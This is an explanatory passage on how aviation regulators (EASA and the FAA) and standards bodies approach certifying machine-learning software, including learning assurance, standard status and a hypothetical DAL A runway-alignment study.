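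For the software itself, EASA asks for "learning assurance". This means planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. EASA and Daedalean worked out the steps together in an earlier project. Engineers call the result the W-shaped process, because it adds a second V to the traditional V-shaped diagram of design followed by testing:

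1. Decide which of the system's requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Collect, label and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success.
4. Train the model.
5. Test the trained model and estimate how well it will do on new inputs.
6. Convert the model for the onboard computer.
7. Check that the converted model still performs as it should.
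8. Have the data and the learning process verified independently.
9. Verify the original requirements on the complete system.

EASA sets objectives for these steps. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must define how complete, accurate and representative the data need to be, then check the data against those standards. They must test the model on independent data that reflect real operations. If they rely on the training software as evidence, they must show that the software can be trusted. The system must record data in service so investigators can work out what happened in an incident.

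One objective is to provide quantifiable generalization bounds. For an image model, the practical way to get such a bound is to test the frozen model on fresh data. About 300,000 independent examples without a failure would support a failure rate of 10^-5, so this method can realistically meet the objective for major failures but not for catastrophic ones. EASA has funded research into more practical methods through the MLEAP project.

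EASA will also initially exclude any learned component that contains items at DAL A or B. Developers can't get around this by describing the model as a small part of a larger system, because EASA applies the full requirements of the assigned level to the model itself.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules, and its 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles rather than detailed requirements. The roadmap says applicants should use existing aviation processes where they work and start with less critical functions, such as advisory functions at DAL D. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The roadmap warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design it.

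When a project raises a new problem, the FAA settles it with the applicant in an "issue paper", as it did with Collins. In meetings with industry, FAA staff have described what they want to know about a trained model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- what error to expect in use, and with what confidence
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
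- whether the data cover every valid input

Applicants must turn these into requirements and show that the finished system meets them.

The FAA has criticised the planned international standard for concentrating on how developers work and saying too little about the resulting model. A learned model at the highest level would probably need evidence about both, as conventional software does.

### How far the rules and standards reach

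Airlines fly between jurisdictions, so manufacturers want one standard that both regulators accept. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It would do for learned software roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a planned publication date of June 2026, after the committee had dealt with about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives the end of the year as the target.

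EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes its progress as of September 2026.

| Document | Latest status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed rules | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not published its responses by September | EASA Levels 1 and 2 |
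| EASA's third guidance paper | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds Level 3 and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Frozen models trained on labelled examples, up to DAL C |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Principles for approving projects one at a time |

None of these gives a developer a route to approval at DAL A. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety analysis calls for a level above C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B. The FAA's approach has no such general limit, but an applicant would have to persuade the agency without an accepted method to follow.

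The position on human oversight is less strict. The draft standard covers uncrewed as well as crewed aircraft, so it does not require a pilot on board. EASA's proposed rules cover only systems that assist people or work under their supervision. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA's Level 3 guidance is only a consultation draft and does not permit anything.

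### A trial argument for Level A

Researchers have begun to examine what a Level A application would involve. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feed a separate neural network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. Conventional flight software combines the three estimates and steers the aircraft.

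The study bases its safety argument on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing software standards. Developers must show that the specified behaviour is what the users need (intent), that the system behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything it does beyond the specification is harmless (innocuity). They can choose their evidence for each property, so they don't have to rely on measures like structural coverage. They still have to find evidence strong enough for Level A, which the study does not claim to have.

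The network in the example shows that much work remains. It was trained on about 179,000 simulated pictures from a single runway, all taken by a camera on the right wing. Each picture was shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels so that a verifier could analyse the network. On test pictures taken at night, its average squared error was four to six times as large as in daylight or under cloud. Three copies of this network would all do worse at night, however many cameras they used.

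Paul and colleagues class wrong steering as catastrophic, whether or not a human can override it. They put a filter in front of each of the three networks to reject unfamiliar pictures, which could lead the network to a wrong answer. But they also class the loss of all three estimates as catastrophic, because the aircraft is still moving fast along the runway and needs steering. If an unusual scene made all three filters reject their pictures at once, the filters would cause that loss.
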